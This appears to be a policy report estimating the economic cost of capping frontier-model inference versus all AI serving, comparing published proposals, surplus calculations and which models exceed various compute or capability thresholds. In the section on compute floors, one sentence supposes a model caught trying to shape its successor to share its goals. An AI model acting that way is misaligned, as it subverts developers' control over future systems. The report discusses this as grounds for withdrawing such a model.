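# The Economic Cost of Capping Frontier-Model Inference Compared with Capping All AI Serving

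## What is the difference between capping frontier models and capping all AI serving?

A cap on inference is a legal limit on running AI models rather than building them. A frontier cap would apply only to models above some threshold of training effort or capability, the small group that developers and lawmakers call "frontier" models. A universal cap would apply to every AI system in service, including small models on a company's own computers and the software that ranks posts in a social-media feed. A frontier cap would cover fewer systems, but whether it would cost less, and by how much, depends on how much frontier models are worth to their users and how well those users could manage with alternatives.

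### Training, inference and serving

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) divides the life of a language model into three stages: pre-training, when the model learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it; post-training, when the developer refines the model, for instance with human feedback; and deployment, when people use it through a chat window or a programming interface. Inference is running the trained model to produce an output, and serving is inference for users or customers. Providers measure input and output text in tokens, which are often only parts of words, and many charge by the token. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, took in $16.95 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Most of it came from token consumption and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

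Engineers measure the size of a computation in FLOP, a count of arithmetic operations, and the speed of chips in FLOP/s, operations per second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law-journal article, likens FLOP to the distance a car has travelled. By that analogy, FLOP/s is the car's speed. A training run ends, so a regulator can state its size as a total. Serving continues for as long as customers send requests, so a cap on it must limit either the speed or the total over some period, such as a quarter.

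One request uses far less computing power ("compute") than a training run, but over the life of a widely used model, requests can use several orders of magnitude more compute than its training. Across a whole company, the split is more even because developers also use a lot of compute on experiments that never become products. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between R&D and inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the AI industry.

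AI companies use some inference internally rather than to serve customers. Ord cites reports that OpenAI ran its o1 model many times to produce training data for the next one, o3. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) distinguishes "external inference", which serves customers, from internal inference, such as evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A cap on serving would not restrict internal inference, while a cap on all inference would also slow research. This report considers only the costs of lost serving.

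### A line that does not stay put

A frontier-only cap must define which models it covers, and existing laws offer possible definitions. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations and applies its strictest rules only to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", but lets its developer argue that it does not match the most advanced models. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for either compute threshold.

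Her larger complaint is that fixed thresholds become outdated. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and projects around 30 notable models above that figure by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A frontier-only cap with a fixed threshold would therefore cover more models each year without any new decision, until it covered a good part of the language-model market. Lawmakers could instead set the threshold relative to the largest training run at the time, which would keep the number of covered models roughly stable but release older models from the cap as developers trained larger ones.

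Training compute is also becoming a somewhat less reliable guide to what a model can do. In Ord's illustration, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well under either legal threshold, might match one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it used 10,000 times as much inference on the task. He adds that such gains often plateau, and that the most capable models will probably still be those with the largest training runs. A training-compute threshold therefore remains usable, but users of models below it can make up part of the capability gap by paying for more tokens.

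Whether a model counts as frontier is a separate question from whether it is open or closed. Anyone with the hardware can download and run an open-weight model, while a closed model's developer, or a cloud partner, runs it for customers. A frontier cap may well cover a large open-weight model and exempt a small closed one. The distinction still affects cost, because open-weight models make up much of what users could switch to. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the best of them four months behind the best closed models in the first half of the year.

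Compute use gives a rough idea of how much more a universal cap would reach. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) tentatively estimates that the five developers with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Likely users of the rest include smaller language-model companies, operators of open-weight models, and systems for recommendation, image generation, biology and robotics. These figures don't measure shares of a serving market, because they mix training with serving and the big laboratories sell small models too.

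Neither cap has a precedent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU AI Act, the revoked 2023 US executive order and the emerging British code of practice, and finds that all three base duties on training compute and none on inference. Ord notes that an EU code expects developers to account for inference compute when they assess a model, but the code does not limit that compute. Even some far stricter plans restrict only training. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, considers an international regime that would prohibit large training runs but leave inference on existing systems unrestricted.

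### Ban, freeze, cut or speed limit

Both caps can take several forms, and the form can matter as much as which models the cap covers. The bluntest is a ban, which requires providers to withdraw the covered models. A freeze holds serving at today's volume, and a percentage cut reduces it below that. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) models a version of the cut in which companies trade permits for the compute they use. A speed limit caps each system's FLOP/s but need not restrict how many systems run. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tabulates the thresholds in proposed international agreements. It separates strict thresholds, above which the proposals forbid an activity, from regulated ones, above which they require a licence or monitoring. A licensing requirement is not itself a cap, but it comes close to one if the regulator issues very few licences.

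"Capping frontier inference" can therefore mean banning a model or making customers use somewhat less of it. A ban costs much more because even the most valuable uses have to move elsewhere or stop. Customers facing a cut can give up the uses they value least, provided that prices or tradable permits allocate the remaining use.

A freeze would take nothing away from anyone on the first day. Its cost would come from the growth it prevents, and growth has been fast. World capacity for running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. By mid-2026 demand for tokens also appeared to be growing much faster than supply, so a freeze would restrict use immediately and raise prices. The cost of a speed limit is harder to estimate, but it would fall mainly on work that has to be quick and that operators cannot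 split among several slower systems.

### What counts as a cost

Regulatory economists have a standard definition of what a restriction costs. EPA (2024), the US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance on economic analysis, defines the social cost of a rule as the value of everything society gives up because of it. Within a market, that is the loss of consumer surplus plus producer surplus. Consumer surplus is what users would have been willing to pay for a service, minus what they did pay. Producer surplus is sellers' revenue minus the costs that vary with output, which is roughly their profit before fixed costs such as research. The reduction in risk for which a government might adopt a cap counts as a benefit and is not part of this sum.

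This definition lets us compare the surplus lost by withdrawing a model with the surplus lost by trimming its use. In a simple textbook market, demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and the price just covers the cost of serving. If a 20 percent cut in volume removes only the least valuable uses, it destroys 4 percent of the surplus (0.2 squared), and a 50 percent cut destroys 25 percent. A ban destroys all of it, not counting what users recover by switching to another model. If the 20 percent cut falls on uses at random, as it might under a crude quota, the loss is 20 percent. Real demand will not follow a straight line, so these figures show only the general pattern. They do suggest that a modest, well-designed cut in frontier serving might cost a small fraction of what a ban would. If a cut raises prices, the extra money users pay goes to sellers, and EPA counts this as a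 transfer, which drops out of the total.

Exposed revenue is the money that the covered models earn now, before anyone adjusts to a cap. It is a poor measure of the cap's cost, though it is the easiest figure to find and public debate tends to use it. Part of the money would move to sellers of permitted models. Another part pays for chips, electricity and staff, which would become available for other work. In *Other business impact target methodology issues* (2019), the RPC, the UK committee that scrutinises the government's impact assessments, likewise tells departments to measure a change in sales by profit. In one of its cases, officials had estimated that shellfish businesses would gain £4.0 million a year from shorter purification times. Subtracting the cost of buying the extra shellfish reduced the estimate to £2.7 million.

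For AI companies the correction is much bigger. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic lost $567 million on nearly $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. Its owners still had something to lose from a cap, because the operating loss is calculated after subtracting the costs of research and training future models, which producer surplus does not subtract. Epoch AI puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure in that quarter at nearly $10 billion. Even if all of this had gone to serving, about $7 billion of revenue would have been left to cover other expenses. Producer surplus lies somewhere between the operating result and the revenue, but the published totals are not detailed enough to calculate it.

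Under a frontier-only cap, the owner of an idle chip can also rent it to someone who serves an exempt model. Under a universal cap no models are exempt, so unless the chip is used for training, society saves little more than the electricity. Each dollar of lost revenue therefore represents a larger real loss under the universal cap.

### One firm under both caps

Suppose a firm pays 100 a month for a frontier model that is worth 250 to it, compared with having no AI model at all. Its surplus is 150. A frontier-only ban forces the firm to switch to an exempt model that costs 15 and is worth 180 to it. Its surplus is now 165, so the ban has left it better off by 15.

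That can only happen if the firm had overlooked the cheaper model, since a firm that had compared the two would already have switched. Such oversights are common enough that EPA accepts that a rule can bring consumers a private gain where they choose badly. The gain here is small, though, and testing the new model and retraining staff would eliminate it if they cost more than 15.

Now make the exempt model worth 120 instead of 180. The firm's surplus falls to 105, a loss of 45. Nothing has changed except retained value, the fraction of a use's value that survives the move to a permitted model, which drops from 72 percent to 48 percent. In general the firm's loss is

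(1 − r) × V − (P − p)

where V is the value of the frontier model to the firm, r the retained value, P the price of the frontier model and p that of the exempt one. The first term is the value that disappears and the second the money saved. At these prices the firm breaks even when r is 66 percent. For a firm that had looked at both models and still chose the dearer one, r is presumably lower than that.

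The total should also include sellers' profits. Suppose serving the firm costs 60 with the frontier model and 10 with the exempt one. The frontier provider then loses 40 in profit, and the exempt provider gains 5. The last column of the table adds a universal ban, which leaves the firm with no model.

| | Frontier-only ban, exempt model worth 180 | Frontier-only ban, exempt model worth 120 | Universal ban |
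|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed revenue | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Retained value | 72% | 48% | 0% |
| Change in the firm's surplus | +15 | −45 | −150 |
| Change in sellers' profit | −35 | −35 | −40 |
| Total | −20 | −80 | −190 |

Exposed revenue is 100 in every column, while the loss to society ranges from 20 to 190. The 190 figure is, if anything, too low, because it is based on the assumption that the chips running the frontier model can be put to equally valuable use elsewhere, which a universal ban would make difficult.

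## What limits on serving have been proposed?

Most published plans for restraining AI would not limit serving, and a few would increase it. Those that do limit it usually forbid companies to deploy models above a certain size or run systems above a certain speed. None of the proposals described here caps total serving worldwide. The cost of a frontier-only cap can therefore be estimated from actual drafts, but a universal cap has to be constructed first.

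### Aguirre's two ceilings

Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, makes the most explicit case for limits on running models. He is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, and he wants hard caps on computation in both training and operation to keep AI from becoming too powerful or too fast. The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes a cap of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation behind any output and a cap of 10^20 FLOP/s on the rate at which a model computes. Both caps would apply to the companies that create and host models, not to end users.

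Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* define the two quantities using a "compute causal graph". The graph for a given output contains every computation whose result, if different, could have changed that output. This includes training the model and preparing its data, as well as the work done after the user's request arrives. If part of the input came from another AI model, the graph also includes the computation behind that part, and so on back to a point where a human made a significant change.

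Output Compute is the total number of operations in the graph. Inference Compute Rate measures how fast that total grows from one output to the next:

Inference Compute Rate = compute used to produce the next output ÷ time between the two outputs

Because Output Compute includes training, a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP already exceeds the first cap, and nobody could legally serve it. (A distilled model's total includes the training compute of the larger model it was distilled from.) For a model just under the cap, the limit would rarely matter in daily use. If training took 9 × 10^26 FLOP, 10^26 would remain for running the model. A system working at the full 10^20 FLOP/s with no human input would use that up in about 12 days. An ordinary chat, at the speeds worked out below, would take about 160,000 years.

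The appendixes would prohibit training and deploying any model above either figure until an international agreement lifts the cap. This is a frontier-only ban with a fixed threshold, plus a speed limit on every kind of AI. No existing model had reached 10^27 FLOP when Aguirre wrote in March 2025.

He would regulate the deployment of systems below the ceilings according to how autonomous, general and intelligent they are. A system strong in two of these traits would need independent audits and a safety case (a documented argument that its risks are acceptably low). National authorities would have to approve both in every country where customers use the system. A system strong in only one trait might need a safety case, depending on its risks and use. His examples of systems with at least one strong trait include GPT-4, self-driving cars, trading bots and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures,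 so the approval process could reach well beyond large language models.

Developers and operators of systems strong in all three would also face strict liability, meaning that they would pay for harm even if nobody had been careless. A company could be exempt because of its system's size only if the system stayed at or below a tenth of the caps. Neither rule limits the volume of serving, but they would make serving more expensive, and a slow regulator could keep a model off the market for months.

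### From operations to chips

Nvidia's H100 chip, a common industry yardstick, performs about 10^15 operations per second at full speed, so Aguirre's speed limit is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

Andrea Miotti and colleagues propose lower speed limits than Aguirre in *A Narrow Path* (2025), a plan that would channel all frontier development through a single international body. According to the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU*, they would ban speeds above 10^19 FLOP/s, a tenth of his figure, and require a licence above 10^17. Their training limits are the same as his, with a ban above 10^27 FLOP and licensing or reporting from 10^25.

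*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti runs, explains what the licences would involve. Cloud companies and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Anyone who develops an application on a licensed model would also need a licence, but would get it automatically unless the application made the model significantly more capable. Most businesses that use frontier models would notice little of this, but they could lose a service, because the proposed rules would forbid the deployment of systems that lack a safety case and let a safety board shut down models or applications.

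| Speed | H100 chips | Approximate power | What the proposals attach to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 100 MW | Prohibition (Aguirre) |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | 10,000 | 10 MW | Prohibition (Miotti and colleagues) |
| 10^18 FLOP/s | 1,000 | 1 MW | Reporting and closer verification (Aguirre) |
| 10^17 FLOP/s | 100 | 0.1 MW | Licence (Miotti and colleagues, ControlAI) |

The power column is based on *How to Catch a GPU*, which estimates that 10,000 H100s use roughly 10 megawatts. The 100 chips at the bottom of the table fit in a 12-metre container, so the licence would cover fairly small commercial hosts. A site with 10,000 chips is a substantial data centre, though small compared with those the largest AI companies use.

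The conversion from FLOP/s to chips goes out of date quickly. A footnote in *Keep the Future Human* equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s or about 100 of Nvidia's newer B200s, priced at around $5 million. At that ratio, $500 million worth of B200s would reach the 10^20 limit. A B200 is only a little more than twice as fast as an H100 in the same number format, so most of the tenfold gap presumably comes from less precise arithmetic, which chips can do faster. A law would have to specify the number format, because that choice alone could shift the limit by a factor of about four. It would also have to specify whether the limit counts the operations that chips could perform or those they do perform. Aguirre's definition refers to compute used, but his verification rules apply to clusters "capable of" a given speed, and chips that serve language models often run far below their maximum.

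### Does a fleet count as one system?

A large provider runs many copies of the same model at once, and each copy handles many users. Aguirre's speed limit could be very expensive if the law treats all those copies and users as one system, but it would cost almost nothing at present if the law treats each user's session separately.

A model that uses 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learned in training) for each token needs about two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 100 tokens per second, one conversation needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s, about a fiftieth of a single H100. If the 10^20 FLOP/s limit applies to each conversation separately, this one uses one five-millionth of it. If the limit applies to the provider's whole fleet, the provider reaches it with five million such conversations at once, or with 500,000 under the 10^19 limit of Miotti and colleagues.

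The definition in *Keep the Future Human* favours the narrow reading. The answer one user receives would not normally change if a stranger had asked a different question, so the stranger's computation is not part of that answer's causal graph. Aguirre also describes the speed limit as applying to a system "of connected neural networks and other software", and two unrelated chats are not connected in any useful sense.

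Other parts of the text suggest that the limit applies to the whole fleet. For a single network doing inference at a steady rate, he approximates the Inference Compute Rate as roughly the total speed of the cluster. That is correct for a cluster working on one problem, but it would greatly overstate the rate for one that answers a million people. His prohibition applies to any "model" above 10^20 FLOP/s, and in common usage all the copies of GPT-4 are one model. He also tells regulators to assume that one computation could have affected another unless there is a clear reason to think otherwise. Since users share chips, memory and scheduling software, a provider might have to prove that users' sessions are independent.

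A third possibility is to count each cluster of chips joined by fast connections separately. This would be the easiest to enforce, since one of the hardware controls Aguirre describes is a list, built into each chip, of the other chips it may communicate with. Providers could also comply easily, because a copy of a model needs only a small part of a large fleet, and copies that serve different customers have little reason to exchange data. A provider with 300,000 chips could divide them into four separate groups, though each group would need some extra spare capacity.

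A rough estimate suggests that the fleet reading would force the biggest providers to shrink, while the other two readings would leave them almost untouched. *How to Catch a GPU* cites Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Suppose that the five largest developers run 40 percent of them, an average of 1.6 million each, which fits Epoch AI's estimate of less than half. If a developer uses between a fifth and a half of its chips to serve customers, its serving fleet has 320,000 to 800,000 chips. Treating each chip as an H100, that fleet has three to eight times the permitted capacity. Even the smaller fleet would slightly exceed the limit at a third of full speed.

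The fleet reading also fits Aguirre's purpose badly. He wants to stop runaway superintelligence, and the number of people using a chatbot at once has little to do with that. Under this reading, a social network that ranked posts on more than 100,000 chips could break the rule, while a far more capable model with few customers would comply. The narrower readings cover what he seems to have in mind, an enormous amount of computation directed at one task. Most commercial work would fall some way below the limit even on those readings. Ten thousand agents cooperating on a single problem, each running a model ten times the size of the one above, would use 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the limit.

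The sensible default for estimating costs is to treat Aguirre's plan as a ban on serving models above 10^27 training FLOP, with a speed limit that hardly matters yet. Anyone drafting the plan into law would need to state the unit, because courts could not determine it from the present wording.

### Stopping training while serving continues

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines a much lower training limit with a much milder rule for serving. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. At the time, even some models slightly behind the frontier exceeded the 10^24 limit. DeepSeek-R1, for instance, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

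The ban applies only to models made after the agreement. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a companion piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where the authors work, confirms that people could keep using any earlier model, including those above the limit. They could also train these models further, using up to 10^23 FLOP. No customer would lose a model on the first day, and the cost would build up over the years as better models failed to arrive. The authors concede that their plan gives up beneficial capabilities and would hurt industry and financial markets.

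Some of its other provisions would still affect serving. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s or their equivalent, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A firm that runs an open-weight model on three eight-chip servers in its own building would have to move them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the agreement would also cap chip production, restrict cloud access for countries that don't join, and require operators to switch off hardware whose use inspectors cannot verify.

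Countries outside a treaty could fare much worse than its members. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published to accompany the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would deny non-members the right to own or operate AI chips that, if unsupervised, could lead to superintelligence. For non-members, this comes close to a ban on all large-scale AI serving within their borders, whatever the model.

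Scher and colleagues tolerate inference, but they say governments must control it as well as training if someone has already trained a system that could cause catastrophic harm merely by running. They say the same applies once AI can substantially automate AI development, because it could then find algorithms efficient enough to offset the limits on hardware. They expect such controls to be more invasive than their own framework, and give this as a reason to act early. They do not specify a threshold or a volume for these controls.

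This condition greatly affects the cost because it depends on what existing models can do. The plan could leave all serving in place if governments adopted it early, but take the best models away from customers if they adopted it late. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that the models available then were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A government using their framework now would have to make that judgement again for much stronger models.

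*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes further in protecting serving. According to Semafor, it aims for a temporary American and Chinese pause in frontier research to give the industry time to put safeguards in place. During this first phase, the world stops all new training runs, probably by verifying that chips perform only inference. Inspectors would do this partly by checking what a data centre is running against a list of approved inference programs and model weights. Customers could keep using listed models as much as the hardware allowed, but a provider could not secretly replace them with new versions.

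*Introducing Plan A*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, describes the later phases. The two governments locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing chips and move them to licensed data centres that each side can audit. In the early 2030s companies resume training under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time. Businesses and people everywhere can use the resulting models. In the mid-2030s the countries stop raising the ceiling and hold it at the level of the most gifted humans for about ten years.

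A ceiling of this kind applies only to frontier models and limits their capability, not the volume of serving. The scenario depends on a huge expansion of serving, with up to billions of AI systems working on research and in the economy. Users would give up only models too capable to be allowed, which would never have been on sale.

### Floors instead of ceilings

The AI Futures Project has also suggested making companies serve more. In August 2026, its *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that American developers spend at least a fixed share of their compute, for example 70 percent, on inference for outside customers. Another 25 percent would go to published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Raising the minimum for inference to 100 percent would amount to a pause in AI development, because companies would have to leave idle any chips they did not use for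 customers.

For users, a floor on serving compute has the opposite effect of a cap. More compute for serving means more tokens and probably lower prices, and the companies keep earning. A very high floor could waste some capacity if customers did not want that much at prices that covered running costs, but this seems unlikely for now because demand is growing faster than supply. The downside for users would be that models improve more slowly.

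The same document includes a rule that would let companies use only models at least nine months old for their own AI research, with no such delay for customers. It also describes a limit on risk, under which outside assessors estimate how likely each company is to cause an existential catastrophe, with 1 percent a month as the example figure. The risk limit is the only option in the set that might take a model out of use. If a company caught a model trying to shape its successor to share its goals, the group would want the company to withdraw the model until it had a remedy.

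Dean and Larsen turned the idea into a more detailed scheme in November. Companies would log what their chips do, publish the split between uses regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and have an independent auditor check it. They would then move compute away from capabilities research. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on this research, starting in January 2027, would delay the start of very rapid AI self-improvement by a year.

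They illustrate the shift with two sample disclosures. In the first, a company spends 19 percent of its compute on serving customers and 64 percent on capabilities research. In the second, serving rises to 51 percent and capabilities research falls to 19 percent, so serving grows by a factor of 2.7 with no new chips. These shares are invented, and a real company might have much less room to shift compute. OpenAI's even split in 2025 would have let it at most double its inference.

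Dean and Larsen count serving as capabilities work only when the company later uses the conversations for training. Such conversations make up 2 percent of compute in the first sample. The cap would therefore discourage companies from training on what their customers write, but it would give them no reason to turn customers away.

### No proposal for a world total

Existing law offers no model for a universal cap either, since none of the instruments that Ansari surveys imposes a duty tied to inference. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals. Four specify thresholds, all of which concern the size of a training run, the speed of a system or the chips in one place, rather than the sum of all serving. The 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count would be enough for about 200 systems running at Aguirre's limit, and his plan does not stop companies from building more.

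The proposals closest to a cap on all AI serving are limits on hardware. Two of the eight proposals, including that of Scher and colleagues, would cap chip production. Some American campaigners want to ban the construction of new data centres. Leahy and Alfour reject this policy on behalf of ControlAI in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, because it does not deal directly with the risks and leaves room to build dangerous AI. Either measure would eventually restrict every kind of AI, including small models, but it would restrict serving only loosely, since companies could use chips now reserved for research to serve customers.

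Capping the volume of inference would require a way to meter it, which Aguirre says secure chips could provide. An authority would license a certain amount of inference, measured in time, operations or tokens, and the chip would stop when that amount ran out. He presents this mainly as a way to switch off a particular model. If it applied to all AI chips and the number of licences were fixed, it would amount to a universal cap, and if companies could also trade the licences, it would resemble the permit market in *AI Cap-and-Trade*. It would still miss the phones, laptops and ordinary processors on which many small models run, and a government would have to go beyond anything in these drafts to cover them.

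## Which models in use today would fall above the line?

The proposals put the line anywhere from 10^24 to 10^27 training FLOP. A ban on serving models above 10^24 would take away nearly every well-known language model, including many that people can download for free. A ban above 10^27 might affect a handful of models or none. Most open-weight models are fairly easy to place above or below the line because their developers publish their size, but the best closed models are much harder to place.

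### Estimating an undisclosed training run

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, three times as many as serving, because the computer also has to work out how to correct each parameter. Therefore

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute. Epoch AI arrives at the same figure.

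Epoch AI often has to estimate a closed model's training compute from indirect evidence, such as the developer's hardware, an executive's remark about cost, or test scores. For test scores, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute and reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would wrongly put it above a 10^25 line. In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that it could not rule out.

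The table combines that list with Epoch AI's data from May 2026, including Epoch's confidence labels. Some older models appear because estimates for them are available. The last column shows scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a combined measure of ability explained below.

| Model | Training FLOP | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, smallest version | 7.2 × 10^23 | Known | – |
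| DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 142 |
| gpt-oss-120b (open-weight) | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 141 |
| Kimi K2.5 (open-weight) | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative | 143 |
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147 |
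| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Undisclosed | – | 143 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Undisclosed | – | 156 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed | – | 169 |

### A line at 10^24

Eight open-weight models in the May data, released between May 2025 and January 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and OpenAI, took between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A line at 10^24 would ban all eight, while one at 10^25 would exempt them. The cost of a frontier-only cap probably changes abruptly between those two figures, because a whole group of substitutes becomes legal at once. A 10^24 limit on serving would be far harsher than the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' plan, which exempts existing models.

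It would also catch some models that run on a good desktop computer, because developers have been training small models on more and more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that recent ones had used 20 times as much data per parameter as a well-known 2022 rule recommends, or roughly 400 tokens per parameter instead of about 20. At that ratio, a model that uses all its parameters for every token crosses 10^24 FLOP of training compute at about 20 billion parameters and 10^25 at about 65 billion. Google's Gemma 4 31B would be at about 2 × 10^24. The smallest Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, was just under 10^24.

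Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, which cuts training compute considerably. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. It would need about 56 trillion training tokens to reach 10^24, more than most developers have reported using, so it is probably exempt. But its ECI score is 145, slightly higher than DeepSeek-R1's. Users would still have useful models under a 10^24 line, but only if they switched to models of this kind.

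### A line at 10^25

The EU AI Act uses this threshold, which places GPT-4, from 2023, above the line and the newer DeepSeek-R1 below it. DeepSeek-R1 used a fifth of GPT-4's training compute but scores 16 points higher.

The newest open-weight models have grown towards the line or past it. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), but the number it uses per token matters more. Kimi K2.5 used about 3 percent of its parameters per token, and its estimated training compute implies about 30 trillion training tokens. If K3.1 Pro used the same share and trained on the same amount of text, it would have taken about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, probably above the line and well below 10^26. Amazon's Ergo is harder to place, because *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) lists it with 55 billion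 active parameters, and training on 30 trillion tokens would put it almost exactly on the line.

K3.1 Pro is also a further-trained version of Kimi K3. A law would have to count the original training run, since otherwise a developer could get almost any model under the line by releasing an update.

Closed-model developers sell cheaper tiers under names such as Haiku, Flash, mini and nano, but don't publish the training compute of these models. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were likely below 10^25 FLOP because they were small. Many other cheap models may also be below 10^25, but the strongest recent ones may not be. The legal definition also matters, because developers often distil small models from their large ones. Under Aguirre's definition, a distilled model that took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train would count as above 10^26 if the model it was distilled from did.

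Epoch AI also lists a few video generators above the line, including OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3, all marked speculative. It found no image, audio, biology or game-playing model that large.

### Lines at 10^26 and 10^27

At 10^26, only closed models are likely to be affected. xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are above the line, and Claude Opus 4 probably is, though Epoch AI's range for it starts at 5 × 10^25. GPT-5 appears to be below. If the estimates are right, a ban at 10^26 in the autumn of 2025 would have removed Grok 4 but left GPT-5 on sale, even though GPT-5 scored higher with less than a seventh of the training compute.

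Earlier GPT models each used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the same step would have taken GPT-5 to 10^27 FLOP, but GPT-5 unexpectedly used less. A new flagship is therefore not necessarily the product of a record training run, which makes it hard to tell whether the current leaders fall above the line. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, notes that OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-6 Astra.

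Even so, most of the current leaders are probably above 10^26. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would exceed that figure by 2026. A company with 300,000 H100s running at 40 percent of full speed would reach 10^27 in just over three months, and the five largest developers probably average about five times that many chips. Any of the five could therefore have crossed even the highest line. It is uncertain whether any has, and with which model, so the immediate cost of Aguirre's ceiling could be zero or could include losing the most valuable models on the market. A regulator with the power to demand training records could settle this quickly.

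### A line drawn by test scores

The alternative is to draw the line by what a model can do. A single test is unsuitable for this, because developers report results on different tests and the best models soon get nearly everything right. The ECI combines many tests into one scale, using the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). That method is adapted from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who took different exams.

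Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The model's expected score, as a fraction of full marks, is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how sharply it separates models near that point. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming problems, both have a difficulty of 145.4. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI but only from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML.

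Epoch AI then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results together. Two models that have never been run on the same test can still be compared through other models that have been run on both sets of tests. The calculation does not use training compute or release date. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, and reports a range of plausible values for every other model.

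A line at 170 would cover only the two current leaders. Epoch AI scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beside it at the top of the index. A line at 160 would add GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI scored the last two at 166.

With the line at 150, the cap would cover much of the middle of the market. On Epoch AI's figures from May, it would cover GPT-5.5 (158), Claude Sonnet 4.6 (153) and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 (152). It would exempt GPT-5.4 mini (149), DeepSeek-V3.2 (146) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (143). Price does not reliably predict which side of the line a model falls on. Gemini 3.5 Flash, from Google's cheaper range, scored 156, the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, released a month earlier.

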